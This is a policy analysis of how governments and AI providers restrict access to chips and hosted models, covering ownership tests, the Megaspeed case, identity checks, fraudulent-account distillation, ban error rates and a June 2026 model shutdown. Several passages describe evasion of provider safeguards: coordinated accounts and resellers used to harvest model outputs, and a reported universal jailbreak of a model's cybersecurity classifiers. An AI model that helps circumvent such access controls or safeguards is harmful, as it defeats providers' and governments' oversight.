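The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls "can only function where physical chokepoints exist". Officials can track goods by serial number, inspect storage sites and visit the buyer. But a customer of a hosted model may supply little more than an email address and an IP address, which a commercial VPN can disguise. An American user can also forward the model's answers to anyone.

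Anthropic's response to the June 2026 order seems to count against this view, even though the company could not sort its users by nationality. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and Anthropic had turned off both models worldwide by midnight. No customs service could recall a shipment of chips so quickly. As Reddie puts it, providers become gatekeepers, because the capability crosses borders while the model stays where it is.

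R Street's claim holds for published weights but is too strong for hosted models, because a provider can cut off any user it can identify. When Commerce let named organisations use Mythos 5 again two weeks later, it chose a criterion that Anthropic could check against its customer records. Working out which accounts to close may take weeks, even though closing them takes seconds, so a provider given only hours to comply must either guess or shut out everyone.

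A physical chokepoint doesn't guarantee control either. The staged servers in the Super Micro case were meant to deceive inspectors during the kind of on-site inspection that R Street describes. Forwarding a model's answers does get around a restriction, but the recipient depends on someone else to keep asking, while the buyer of a smuggled chip can use it for years.

### Choosing a target for each aim

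The right target depends on what stage a dangerous system has reached. Barnett and colleagues distinguish restrictions on training from restrictions on running a finished model, and note that training restrictions matter less once a dangerous model exists. Chip controls also take months or years to have much effect because they don't affect existing stocks, so they work poorly in an emergency. To stop a system that is already running, someone has to reach the servers it runs on. The provider can do this for a hosted model, but if the weights have been downloaded, it requires the cooperation of whoever operates the machines, who may be unknown or unwilling to help.

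| Aim | Best target | Why | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the training of large models | chips, including large rented clusters | training occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months | smuggled chips and existing stocks |
| Stop one kind of use | requests and tools on a hosted model | the provider can block some requests and leave the rest | users of published weights can ignore the block |
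| Exclude one party | its accounts and cloud contracts | other customers keep their access | new accounts and intermediaries |
| Stop a running system | the servers it runs on | the operator can cut the power or network at once | copies running elsewhere |

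## Who owns or controls the company behind a resource?

A government that wants to keep chips or models from one company must also decide which related companies to cut off, because the customer named in the contract may be a subsidiary, joint venture or shell company. Rule-makers use four tests. A name test covers the companies on a published list. An ownership test also covers companies in which listed parties hold a certain share, usually half. A control test covers companies whose decisions a listed party can direct, whatever share it holds. A headquarters test covers every company whose ultimate parent is based in a given country, even if the company isn't listed.

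Software can check a company's name in seconds, but to check its ownership, someone has to follow shareholdings up through several companies, perhaps in several countries. Control is even harder to check, because the evidence may be in private contracts.

### The Entity List and the Affiliates Rule

BIS's main list of restricted parties is the Entity List, which names foreign parties that American officials consider a threat to national security or foreign policy and that exporters need a licence to supply. Until September 2025 a listing applied to a company and its branches but not to legally separate subsidiaries, so a listed company could set up a new firm and buy through it until BIS listed that one too. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reports that BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in 2023 but took until March 2025 to list six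 of its subsidiaries, including some that had allegedly helped it get around the restrictions. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) points out that a list also becomes less useful when officials stop adding to it, because buyers keep switching to new intermediaries. BIS added no one between October 2025 and late November 2026.

The Affiliates Rule, which BIS adopted on 29 September 2025, added an ownership test. Under the rule, a foreign company counts as listed if listed parties own 50% or more of it (Federal Register, 2025). Washington suspended the rule after six weeks in return for China's suspension of new export controls on rare-earth minerals (National Law Review, 2026). BIS set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), and on that day extended it to 10 January 2027. BIS has not changed the rule's substance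 (Dechert, *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*, 2026), so the rule will return in its original form unless BIS acts again. For now, an Entity List restriction applies to a separate subsidiary only if BIS has named it.

### How the Affiliates Rule counts stakes

Suppose one listed firm owns 30% of a company and another listed firm owns 20%. BIS adds the stakes together, so the company reaches the 50% threshold and the rule covers it, even if the two owners don't cooperate. If the smaller stake were 19%, the rule would not apply.

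If the two owners face different restrictions, the company they share gets the stricter terms. In BIS's example, owner A needs a licence for everything under the export regulations, and BIS reviews its applications with a presumption of denial. Owner B needs a licence only for items on the control list, and BIS decides case by case. The jointly owned company gets A's terms even if A holds the smaller stake. In principle, a 1% owner's terms could apply to a company in which a less restricted firm holds 49%.

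Suppose a listed firm owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C. The rule covers B because of its owner, and BIS then counts B's whole stake in C as a covered stake. C is therefore restricted, although the listed firm's economic share of it is only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If the chain had two more such links, the firm's share of the last company would be about 6%, and the rule would still cover that company.

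Conversely, if the listed firm owns 49% of B and B owns all of C, the rule covers neither company, even though the firm's economic share of C is 49%. BIS looks for an unbroken chain of large holdings, a rough sign of influence, rather than for the party that receives the profits.

The rule doesn't apply when a firm owns 49% of a company and appoints its board, because it counts only shares, not influence. BIS treats a large minority stake or overlapping boards as a red flag, meaning the exporter should investigate further. BIS can also add such a company to the Entity List by name. When it issued the rule, BIS asked for comments on whether to lower the threshold.

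Exporters may not be able to find out how much of a foreign customer a listed party owns. If they know that it owns some but can't determine the share, they have to resolve the question, get a licence or find an exception that applies before they ship. BIS can penalise a violation even when the exporter knew of no listed owner, and the exporter's ignorance affects only the size of the penalty. The rule leaves exporters to do much of the investigating, and in countries where share registers are private, many will probably turn away lawful customers they can't check.

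The Affiliates Rule covers only foreign companies. Inspur's Californian subsidiary changed its name after BIS listed its parent, and it reportedly exported at least $5.6 billion of chips to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*). The rule would not have stopped Nvidia from supplying that subsidiary, although other export rules still applied to the subsidiary's exports.

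### The Treasury, British and EU tests

BIS copied the 50% threshold and the practice of adding owners' stakes together from the US Treasury, which has long used them for financial sanctions. The Treasury freezes a covered company's American property and forbids Americans nearly all dealings with it, while BIS requires a licence for items under US export rules, even when the seller is foreign. The Treasury's rule is also still in force, so sanctions apply today to a company that a sanctioned party half owns, but export restrictions may not apply to one that an Entity List company half owns.

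British and EU sanctions rules test for control as well as ownership. These asset-freeze rules are not specific to AI, but a drafter could use the same tests for chips or models. In Britain, the restrictions on a sanctioned person also apply to a company if that person holds more than 50% of its shares or votes, or can appoint or remove most of its board. They also apply if the person could reasonably be expected to get their way in the company's affairs by any other means. EU guidance sets the ownership threshold at 50% or more and lists signs of control, such as the power to appoint most of the board or the right to use the company's assets.

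The three cases come out differently, assuming that each owner is on the relevant government's list:

| Case | US 50% rules | British test | EU test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two listed firms own 30% and 20% | covered | covered only if one of them has control, because 50% is not more than 50% | covered |
| A listed firm owns half of B, which owns half of C | C covered | C covered only if the listed firm has control | C probably covered |
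| A listed firm owns 49% and appoints most of the board | not covered | covered | covered |

A control test is harder to evade than an ownership test, but people may disagree about where control ends. In *Mints v National Bank Trust*, a 2023 case about a Russian bank, the English Court of Appeal suggested that on a literal reading Vladimir Putin might control every company in Russia. A High Court judge soon took a narrower view and looked for influence a person already has rather than influence they could acquire. An exporter with a day to decide whether to ship can't easily make that judgement, whereas an ownership percentage gives a definite answer when the records are available.

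### Where the ultimate parent has its headquarters

BIS uses a headquarters test in the licence requirements for advanced chips described earlier. This is a bit like a control test, except that officials presume a government can put pressure on any company based in its territory instead of assessing each case.

The tests give different results for Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean company. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* reports that Apex's immediate owner is a Cayman Islands holding company and its ultimate owner is Alibaba Group Holding. A name test would not have covered Apex before BIS added it to the Entity List in November 2026. The Affiliates Rule would not have covered it either, because Alibaba was not on the list. Nor would a rule based on where the parent is incorporated, since Alibaba Group Holding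 is a Cayman company. The headquarters test does cover Apex, because Alibaba has its headquarters in Hangzhou.

That test is very broad, because it treats a Chinese toy maker's subsidiary like a military supplier's. It may also stop applying if a company moves its headquarters but keeps its Chinese owners and engineers. Reuters' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) describes Chinese firms that "Singapore-wash", or base themselves in Singapore to reduce the risks of US-China tension.

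### How many companies an ownership rule adds

WireScreen, a firm that maps Chinese corporate ownership, estimated in 2025 that the Affiliates Rule would raise the number of restricted Chinese companies from about 1,300 to about 20,000. It started from each company already restricted and followed its recorded shareholdings down to other companies. Because the count relies on these records, it leaves out stakes that someone else holds on a restricted company's behalf, and it can include dormant companies that have never bought anything American.

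BIS expected only 245 additional licence applications a year, including those involving other countries, or about one for every 76 of the newly covered Chinese companies. Many of the 20,000 companies probably never buy goods that need a licence. Exporters may also drop a customer without applying, especially if BIS is likely to refuse, so the number of applications could understate how much trade the rule stops.

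### What companies do in response

The easiest way around a 50% rule is to sell just enough shares to fall below the line. A listed firm that owns 51% of a subsidiary can sell 2% to a friendly investor and keep most of its influence. The Treasury's general rule takes no account of control, but the Treasury has guarded against this tactic when negotiating with individual companies. In 2019 it lifted sanctions on the Russian energy and metals group En+ after Oleg Deripaska, a sanctioned businessman, cut his stake from about 70% to about 45%. It also insisted on limits to his voting rights and on changes to the board.

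The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and by 2020 further restrictions had cut it off from most advanced phone chips. In November 2020 Huawei sold Honor, its budget phone brand, to a new company backed by the Shenzhen city government and a group of phone dealers. Huawei said it would keep no shares in Honor and have no say in its management. Honor could then buy chips from the American company Qualcomm and offer Google's services on its phones abroad.

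Some members of Congress called the sale an evasion and asked the Commerce Department to list Honor. Press reports in 2021 said that the agencies responsible for the list had split evenly, and Honor stayed off it. On the recorded facts, Huawei owns none of Honor, so an ownership test would not cover it. A control test would cover it only if officials had evidence that Huawei still directed the company. Honor meets the headquarters test because it is based in Shenzhen, but BIS uses that test for AI chips, not ordinary phone chips.

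The sale hurt Huawei, which lost a business that sold tens of millions of phones a year, so the restriction worked to some extent if its aim was to weaken the company. It achieved much less if the aim was to keep American chips from the Chinese phone industry, because the same engineers went on designing phones for a new owner. A drafter has to know which of these is the goal before deciding whether a genuine sale should end a restriction.

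### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China, is a harder case because it's still unclear who is behind it. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company. In March 2023 it changed its name and passed to Huang Le Limited, according to The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, was Megaspeed's managing director from March to November of that year. Then Swiftdata, a Singaporean company only weeks old, became the sole shareholder.

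Swiftdata and Megaspeed have the same sole director, Tan Yong Pong, and the same company secretary. When reporters visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, they found an interior design firm whose co-founder said he did not know Swiftdata. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024.

Those facts come from company filings and site visits, but the allegations go further. US investigators say that Alice Huang used shell companies to gain access to 240,000 restricted chips, according to CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China*. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, examined the corporate records and says only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's inquiry found no evidence of diversion, according to ABP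 Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026). The Commerce and Justice Departments described their investigation in a joint statement in November 2026 but announced no charges, according to DTL's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had made false declarations about server purchases, but judged that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed (The Straits Times, *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, 2026). Her recorded term as managing director ended in November 2023, but American and Singaporean officials interviewed her as chief executive when they visited in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left that August. Someone who checked only the record of directors would have missed her role during those 21 months.

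None of the four tests would have clearly restricted Megaspeed before November 2026. BIS had not named it, and its recorded owner was an unlisted Singaporean company. Its recorded ultimate parent was also in Singapore, so the headquarters test would have applied only if someone had shown that Swiftdata had a Chinese parent company. Under a control test, officials would have had to prove who directed Megaspeed, which investigators in two countries have not publicly done after about two years.

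Shareholdings may not show who has the most influence over a company. Megaspeed's liabilities at the end of 2024 were also almost $3 billion, so the shareholder had supplied very little of the money. Alibaba's subsidiary Apex prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity and took some of their assets as security, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. One of those companies, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate Speedmatrix, had pledged computer equipment to Apex in June 2024. The source called such arrangements common in the industry, but a customer that has prepaid billions and can seize the servers may have more influence than the registered owner.

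### The November 2026 listing and Footnote 4

On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four other companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or could become involved in diverting advanced chips, which is a much lower standard than proof of smuggling. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

BIS had to name the subsidiaries because the Affiliates Rule was suspended. Even with the rule in force, naming Megaspeed would not have covered Swiftdata, because the rule extends restrictions from a company to the companies it owns, not to its owners. Naming each company also spared BIS a dispute about shareholdings. The Straits Times describes one of the seven named companies, MSFusion of Malaysia, as a Megaspeed subsidiary. *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, in the Chinese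 state newspaper Global Times, reports that MSFusion denies any equity link.

Critics then questioned whether the listing would work. US export rules cover some foreign-made goods if American technology went into making them. For certain companies on the Entity List, BIS adds the Footnote 4 designation, which extends the rules to more of these goods. BIS had used it in earlier listings over AI chips but left it off all seven entries in this one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that BIS could block sales to Megaspeed without it, since TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that BIS rejected this reading and said exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, even if it was made abroad.

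BIS appears to be right about the most powerful chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate provision already applies US rules to these chips wherever they are made. The listing adds a licence requirement with a presumption of denial, which is stricter than the case-by-case review that Singaporean and Malaysian buyers otherwise face. McGuire's objection is stronger for weaker AI chips, networking chips and other foreign-made data-centre equipment, which Megaspeed may still be able to buy. BIS has not said whether it left the footnote off on purpose.

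### Ownership rules that companies set themselves

Suppliers can act on suspicion sooner than governments can. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, 17 months before BIS listed the company, and Nvidia did not have to publish a reason or prove anything.

Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 combines several of the tests. It applies the 50% threshold described earlier and, more broadly, bars companies whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported region such as China. Anthropic argued that such companies could face legal demands, wherever they operate, to share data or help intelligence services, and that they could use its models to build competing ones. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

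A joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a German company does not meet Anthropic's threshold of more than 50%, but BIS's threshold of 50% or more would cover it if the Chinese partner were listed. Anthropic could still refuse the venture under its broader language about control. Anthropic's percentage clause counts only ownership by companies, so it may not cover a Singaporean start-up owned personally by a Chinese founder.

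Other providers have set different limits. OpenAI and Google, for example, have sold to Singaporean subsidiaries of Chinese groups. A Chinese group that loses access to Claude can therefore switch to a rival's model, which limits what Anthropic's rule can achieve alone. The rule still protects Anthropic's models against copying by those customers.

Anthropic can't compel anyone to reveal their shareholders, so it depends on public records, what customers declare and signs in how they use the service. A customer with Megaspeed's recorded structure, a Singaporean company wholly owned by another Singaporean company, would pass a check of ownership percentages.

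## Who is behind an account?

Even a provider that knows who owns its customer may not know who is using the account. It sees a payment, a phone number and requests, and has to infer the user's location, nationality, employer and purpose from them.

### What a provider can observe

| Signal | Location | Nationality | Employer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | country of the card's issuer | almost nothing | shown if a company pays | almost nothing |
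| Phone number | country that issued it | almost nothing | rarely | nothing |
| Postal address | where the customer claims to be | nothing | sometimes | nothing |
| Network address | usually the right country, unless disguised | nothing | sometimes, from a company's own network | nothing |
| Identity document | little, since a passport holder can live anywhere | one citizenship, if it is a passport | nothing | nothing |
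| Behaviour | hints from language and working hours | weak hints | sometimes, from the user's documents | the best evidence available |

Customers supply much of this information themselves, so they can easily lie unless someone checks. But a mismatch between details doesn't prove that anyone lied. A Brazilian student in London may pay with a Brazilian card, keep her Brazilian phone number and connect through her university's network.

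A user's behaviour can show what the other signals can't. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts whose users posed online as Americans and Chinese immigrants, then asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that discussed the operation's security. No card or phone number would have revealed this, but OpenAI had to examine what users wrote to find it.

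A provider may be able to see a user's purpose only by comparing many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

### Nationality and location

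To block a country, a provider looks up each request's IP address in a location database and refuses requests from that country. Some users will disguise their location, but the check requires almost no resources and the provider can repeat it for every request.

A nationality rule requires information that providers have mostly never collected and that better location data wouldn't supply. An order against foreign nationals would bar a Brazilian nurse who lives in Houston, even if she has a Texan address, an American card and an American phone number. It would allow an American teacher who lives in São Paulo and whose signals all look Brazilian.

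Documents could settle both cases, but the provider would have to ask everyone for them, because it can't tell citizens from foreigners without them. Only about half of Americans hold a passport, and a standard US driving licence doesn't show citizenship. Dual citizens also complicate rules against particular nationalities, since someone with Canadian and Iranian citizenship can show the Canadian passport.

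With a business account, the provider may know only the company's name. American employers record on a federal form whether each new employee is a citizen, so a company could in principle sort its staff by citizenship and certify the result. Greenberg Traurig advises customers to map which users and business units had access to the models covered by the June 2026 order. But the provider would depend on thousands of customers doing this properly, and nobody could do it for people with personal accounts. Anthropic had only one evening to comply, and it cut off all users.

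### How identity checks work

Anthropic began asking some consumers for identity documents in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (2026). Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that a user may get the request when trying to use certain capabilities or during a routine check. The procedure is:

1. The user photographs an original passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic doesn't accept copies or digital IDs.
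2. The user may also have to take a live selfie, for comparison with the document.
3. Persona, an outside company, runs the check and keeps the images. Anthropic can view the records, for example during an appeal, but says it doesn't copy the images or train models on them.
4. A user who fails can try again and then contact Anthropic.

Someone who verifies an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. This helps show that the company exists and that a real person is acting for it. Anthropic's list of required information doesn't mention shareholders, so passing the check is little evidence of who owns the company.

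The check is also weak evidence of nationality, because a user can pass with a driving licence. It shows only who was in front of the camera during the check. If the user later shares the login, the account still counts as verified.

OpenAI introduced a similar check for API customers in April 2025. To use certain advanced models, an organisation needed someone to show a government ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit slows down anyone using a single passport to open many accounts. Large cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure have usually asked self-service customers for only a payment card and a phone number, though they learn more about big customers while negotiating contracts.

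Chinese law is stricter and requires many online services to register their users' real identities. The services usually do this through phone numbers, which telephone companies have tied to identity cards. A Chinese provider can therefore learn much more from a user's phone number than an American provider can.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. Providers would have had to determine which customers were foreign and record those customers' names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers, and the IP address and time of each login. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer's transaction could allow someone to train a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks.

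The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, supported the aim but objected to the method. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* points out that providers would have to demand documents from Americans too, to confirm they weren't foreign. It also argues that the reports on model training would conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which bars providers from giving the government a subscriber's email address or payment details without a subpoena or similar legal process. CDT asked the department to drop the reports, limit them to companies outside the Act, or explain how the reports complied with it.

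The objection is stronger against the reports than against the checks, because a provider can inspect a passport without telling the government, and officials can subpoena the record if they need it. But years of stored login records would also attract hackers, so CDT had good reason to ask for less data and shorter storage.

The department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the training reports, but not the 2021 order behind the identity checks. The chip rule of November 2026 pushes data centres outside the United States, but not those inside it, to identify their customers.

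Newer technology could address part of CDT's objection. EU law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These wallets should let people prove one fact, such as their nationality, without showing the rest of a document. Providers would first have to accept them, and Anthropic's ban on digital IDs seems to rule them out.

### Accounts that hide their user

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had collected another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude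 AI model capabilities* (2026).

Such accounts are hard to spot one at a time. The Alibaba campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could match. Some accounts were probably much more active than others, but a daily limit low enough to stop the average one would also stop many ordinary customers.

Anthropic says it identified the February campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Request metadata led to particular DeepSeek researchers, and Moonshot's matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

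Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls, and its announcement doesn't include the underlying records. Anthropic says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms, which gives its claims some support.

OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a letter to the House of Representatives. According to Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to harvest answers. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) adds that OpenAI traced most of this hostile activity to China. OpenAI's regular threat reports, which also cover scams and covert propaganda, count networks rather than accounts. OpenAI has disrupted and reported more than 40 such networks since February 2024.

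### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies said the companies had spread their requests across accounts, cloud providers and resellers since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction.

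The agencies advised providers to look for accounts with high use for their subscription, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum use, and groups of accounts that behave alike. They also recommended giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, because a distiller who knew would switch to another route. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers with no way of knowing. Such a customer would not know to appeal, unlike one who had been banned.

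China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless the next day. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The Next Web reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

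The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* confirms that it isn't illegal. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale either. But a customer who opens accounts under false names breaks the provider's terms even if the training is lawful, and the ministry's general defence of distillation doesn't address that accusation. In July, Chinese officials had told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

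### Unofficial resellers

When someone buys access from an unofficial reseller, the provider sees only the reseller's accounts. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. SecureWorld reports that the US agencies describe a grey market that sells access at a fraction of the official price. One reseller account may therefore serve both a laboratory collecting training data and a student who wants help with an essay, and the provider can't close it for only one of them.

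Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which reports on the company's filing for its stock-market listing. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026), a Russian trade report, puts the amount between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion and says the violations include unauthorised resale and use from unsupported countries.

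The estimate doesn't show how much came from resale alone, but it does show that enforcement costs Anthropic revenue, because these customers pay the company until it finds and closes their accounts. Anthropic tightened its checks in August and September, and many Russian users lost access in October.

### How many innocent users does a check catch?

Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, and 0.1% of them, or 100,000, belong to people a restriction is meant to stop. A check that is right 99% of the time flags 99,000 of these target accounts, but also 1% of the other 99.9 million, which is 999,000. Only about 9% of the flagged accounts are targets, so closing them all would shut out about ten innocent users for every target.

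A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Running another 99% accurate check on the flagged accounts would leave 98,010 targets and 9,990 others, so 91% of the remaining accounts would be targets. In practice the mistakes are often related. For example, a traveller with a foreign card on a hotel network might fail a location check and a payment check for the same reason.

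When targets are common, the bigger problem is the people a check misses. Suppose 70 million of the 100 million users are foreign nationals and an order bars them all. The same check would wrongly block 300,000 citizens and leave 700,000 foreign nationals with access. A provider that must block every foreign national can't rely on this check.

Real enforcement figures are harder to interpret because nobody knows how many accounts deserved a ban. The first row of this table comes from Anthropic (2025), the second from Anthropic (2026), and the third from Anthropic's latest figures (2026). They cover every kind of rule-breaking, not only hidden identities.

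| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. This suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes per ban as it banned more people, although it may also have become more willing to grant appeals.

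The last row isn't enough to calculate how often Anthropic bans users by mistake. Anthropic overturned 0.4% of its bans, but more than 96% of banned users never appealed, and some of them may have been innocent. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were overturned, about 1.2 million users would have lost their accounts by mistake. The true number is probably lower, because innocent people have more reason to appeal, while someone running thousands of false accounts can open new ones. But Anthropic may have rejected some appeals that deserved to succeed.

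Users complain that they can't find out what they did wrong. *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (ASI 启示录, 2026), a Chinese article sympathetic to banned users, describes a paying developer who lost access on 3 October. Anthropic rejected the developer's appeal with a general reference to its usage policy, without citing a specific clause. The article isn't enough to establish whether the ban was justified, but a user who doesn't know the accusation will struggle to disprove it.

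A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the ban was wrong. Mosregtoday's *Забанили после загранпаспорта* retells the story of a Russian user whose account Anthropic closed immediately after he showed his passport. He appealed and got it back about three hours later. He suspected that his passport, location or changing network addresses had caused the ban, but Anthropic didn't tell him the reason. He said he was working from Russia, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so the ban was correct under its location rule and Anthropic shouldn't have reversed it.

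### When the user is an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, often without a person approving each one. It usually uses the login or API key of the person or company that set it up, so the provider may be unable to tell its requests from theirs.

Suppose an American manager at a logistics company in Ohio sets up an agent to read the overnight shipping reports and send a summary to ten colleagues every morning. Three of the colleagues are foreign nationals. The company holds the account, the manager wrote the instructions and the colleagues read the summary, but nobody is at a keyboard when the agent calls the model. This hardly matters under a country block, because the request comes from Ohio, but under a nationality rule someone has to decide which of these people is the user.

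Anthropic's terms make the company responsible for its account, but they don't settle who has had access. If foreign employees' indirect use counts as a deemed export, as Greenberg Traurig warn it may, the company would have to take the three colleagues off the list or move the agent to another model. Greenberg Traurig also advise companies to check their software's fallback settings, because a program may switch to a restricted model without anyone choosing it.

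In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed giving AI agents their own credentials by extending OAuth and a related identity standard. Many online services already use the OAuth standard to let people give an app limited access to an account without handing over their password. Under the proposal, an agent would present a signed credential that identifies the agent and the person or company it acts for, and lists what that party has authorised it to do.

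The Ohio company's credential might allow its agent to summarise shipping reports until the end of the month. If the agent asked for code to break into a server, the provider could refuse because nobody had authorised that. The company could also certify that everyone who receives the summaries is allowed to have them. If the agent passed part of the job to a second agent, the second agent's credential could record who had delegated the work, so the provider could trace the work back to the company.

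The provider still has to trust whoever signs the credential. A reseller that runs 20,000 fraudulent accounts could also sign false statements about its customers, so these credentials would mainly help honest companies comply. A provider could refuse agents that lack a credential from a trusted issuer, but this would cut off many harmless programs whose owners never applied for one.

Credentials could also compromise privacy by tying every automated request to a named person. One solution is a credential that shows only that the issuer has verified the person responsible and that the rule allows them access. The issuer would keep the name and disclose it only under a court order.

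## What does fast authorisation cost in precision?

Tracing a company's owners or checking users' nationality takes days at best, and officials who fear an imminent attack may decide not to wait. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models about a day after officials heard of a flaw in one of them. The order applied to foreigners, but within five hours nobody could use either model.

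### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted Project Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Mythos 5 lacked those for cybersecurity. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request as risky, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also said at launch that Britain's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests.

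Officials already had doubts about how Anthropic chose its partners. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the added organisations, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

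On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. on Friday, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they didn't describe. The models stayed up, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

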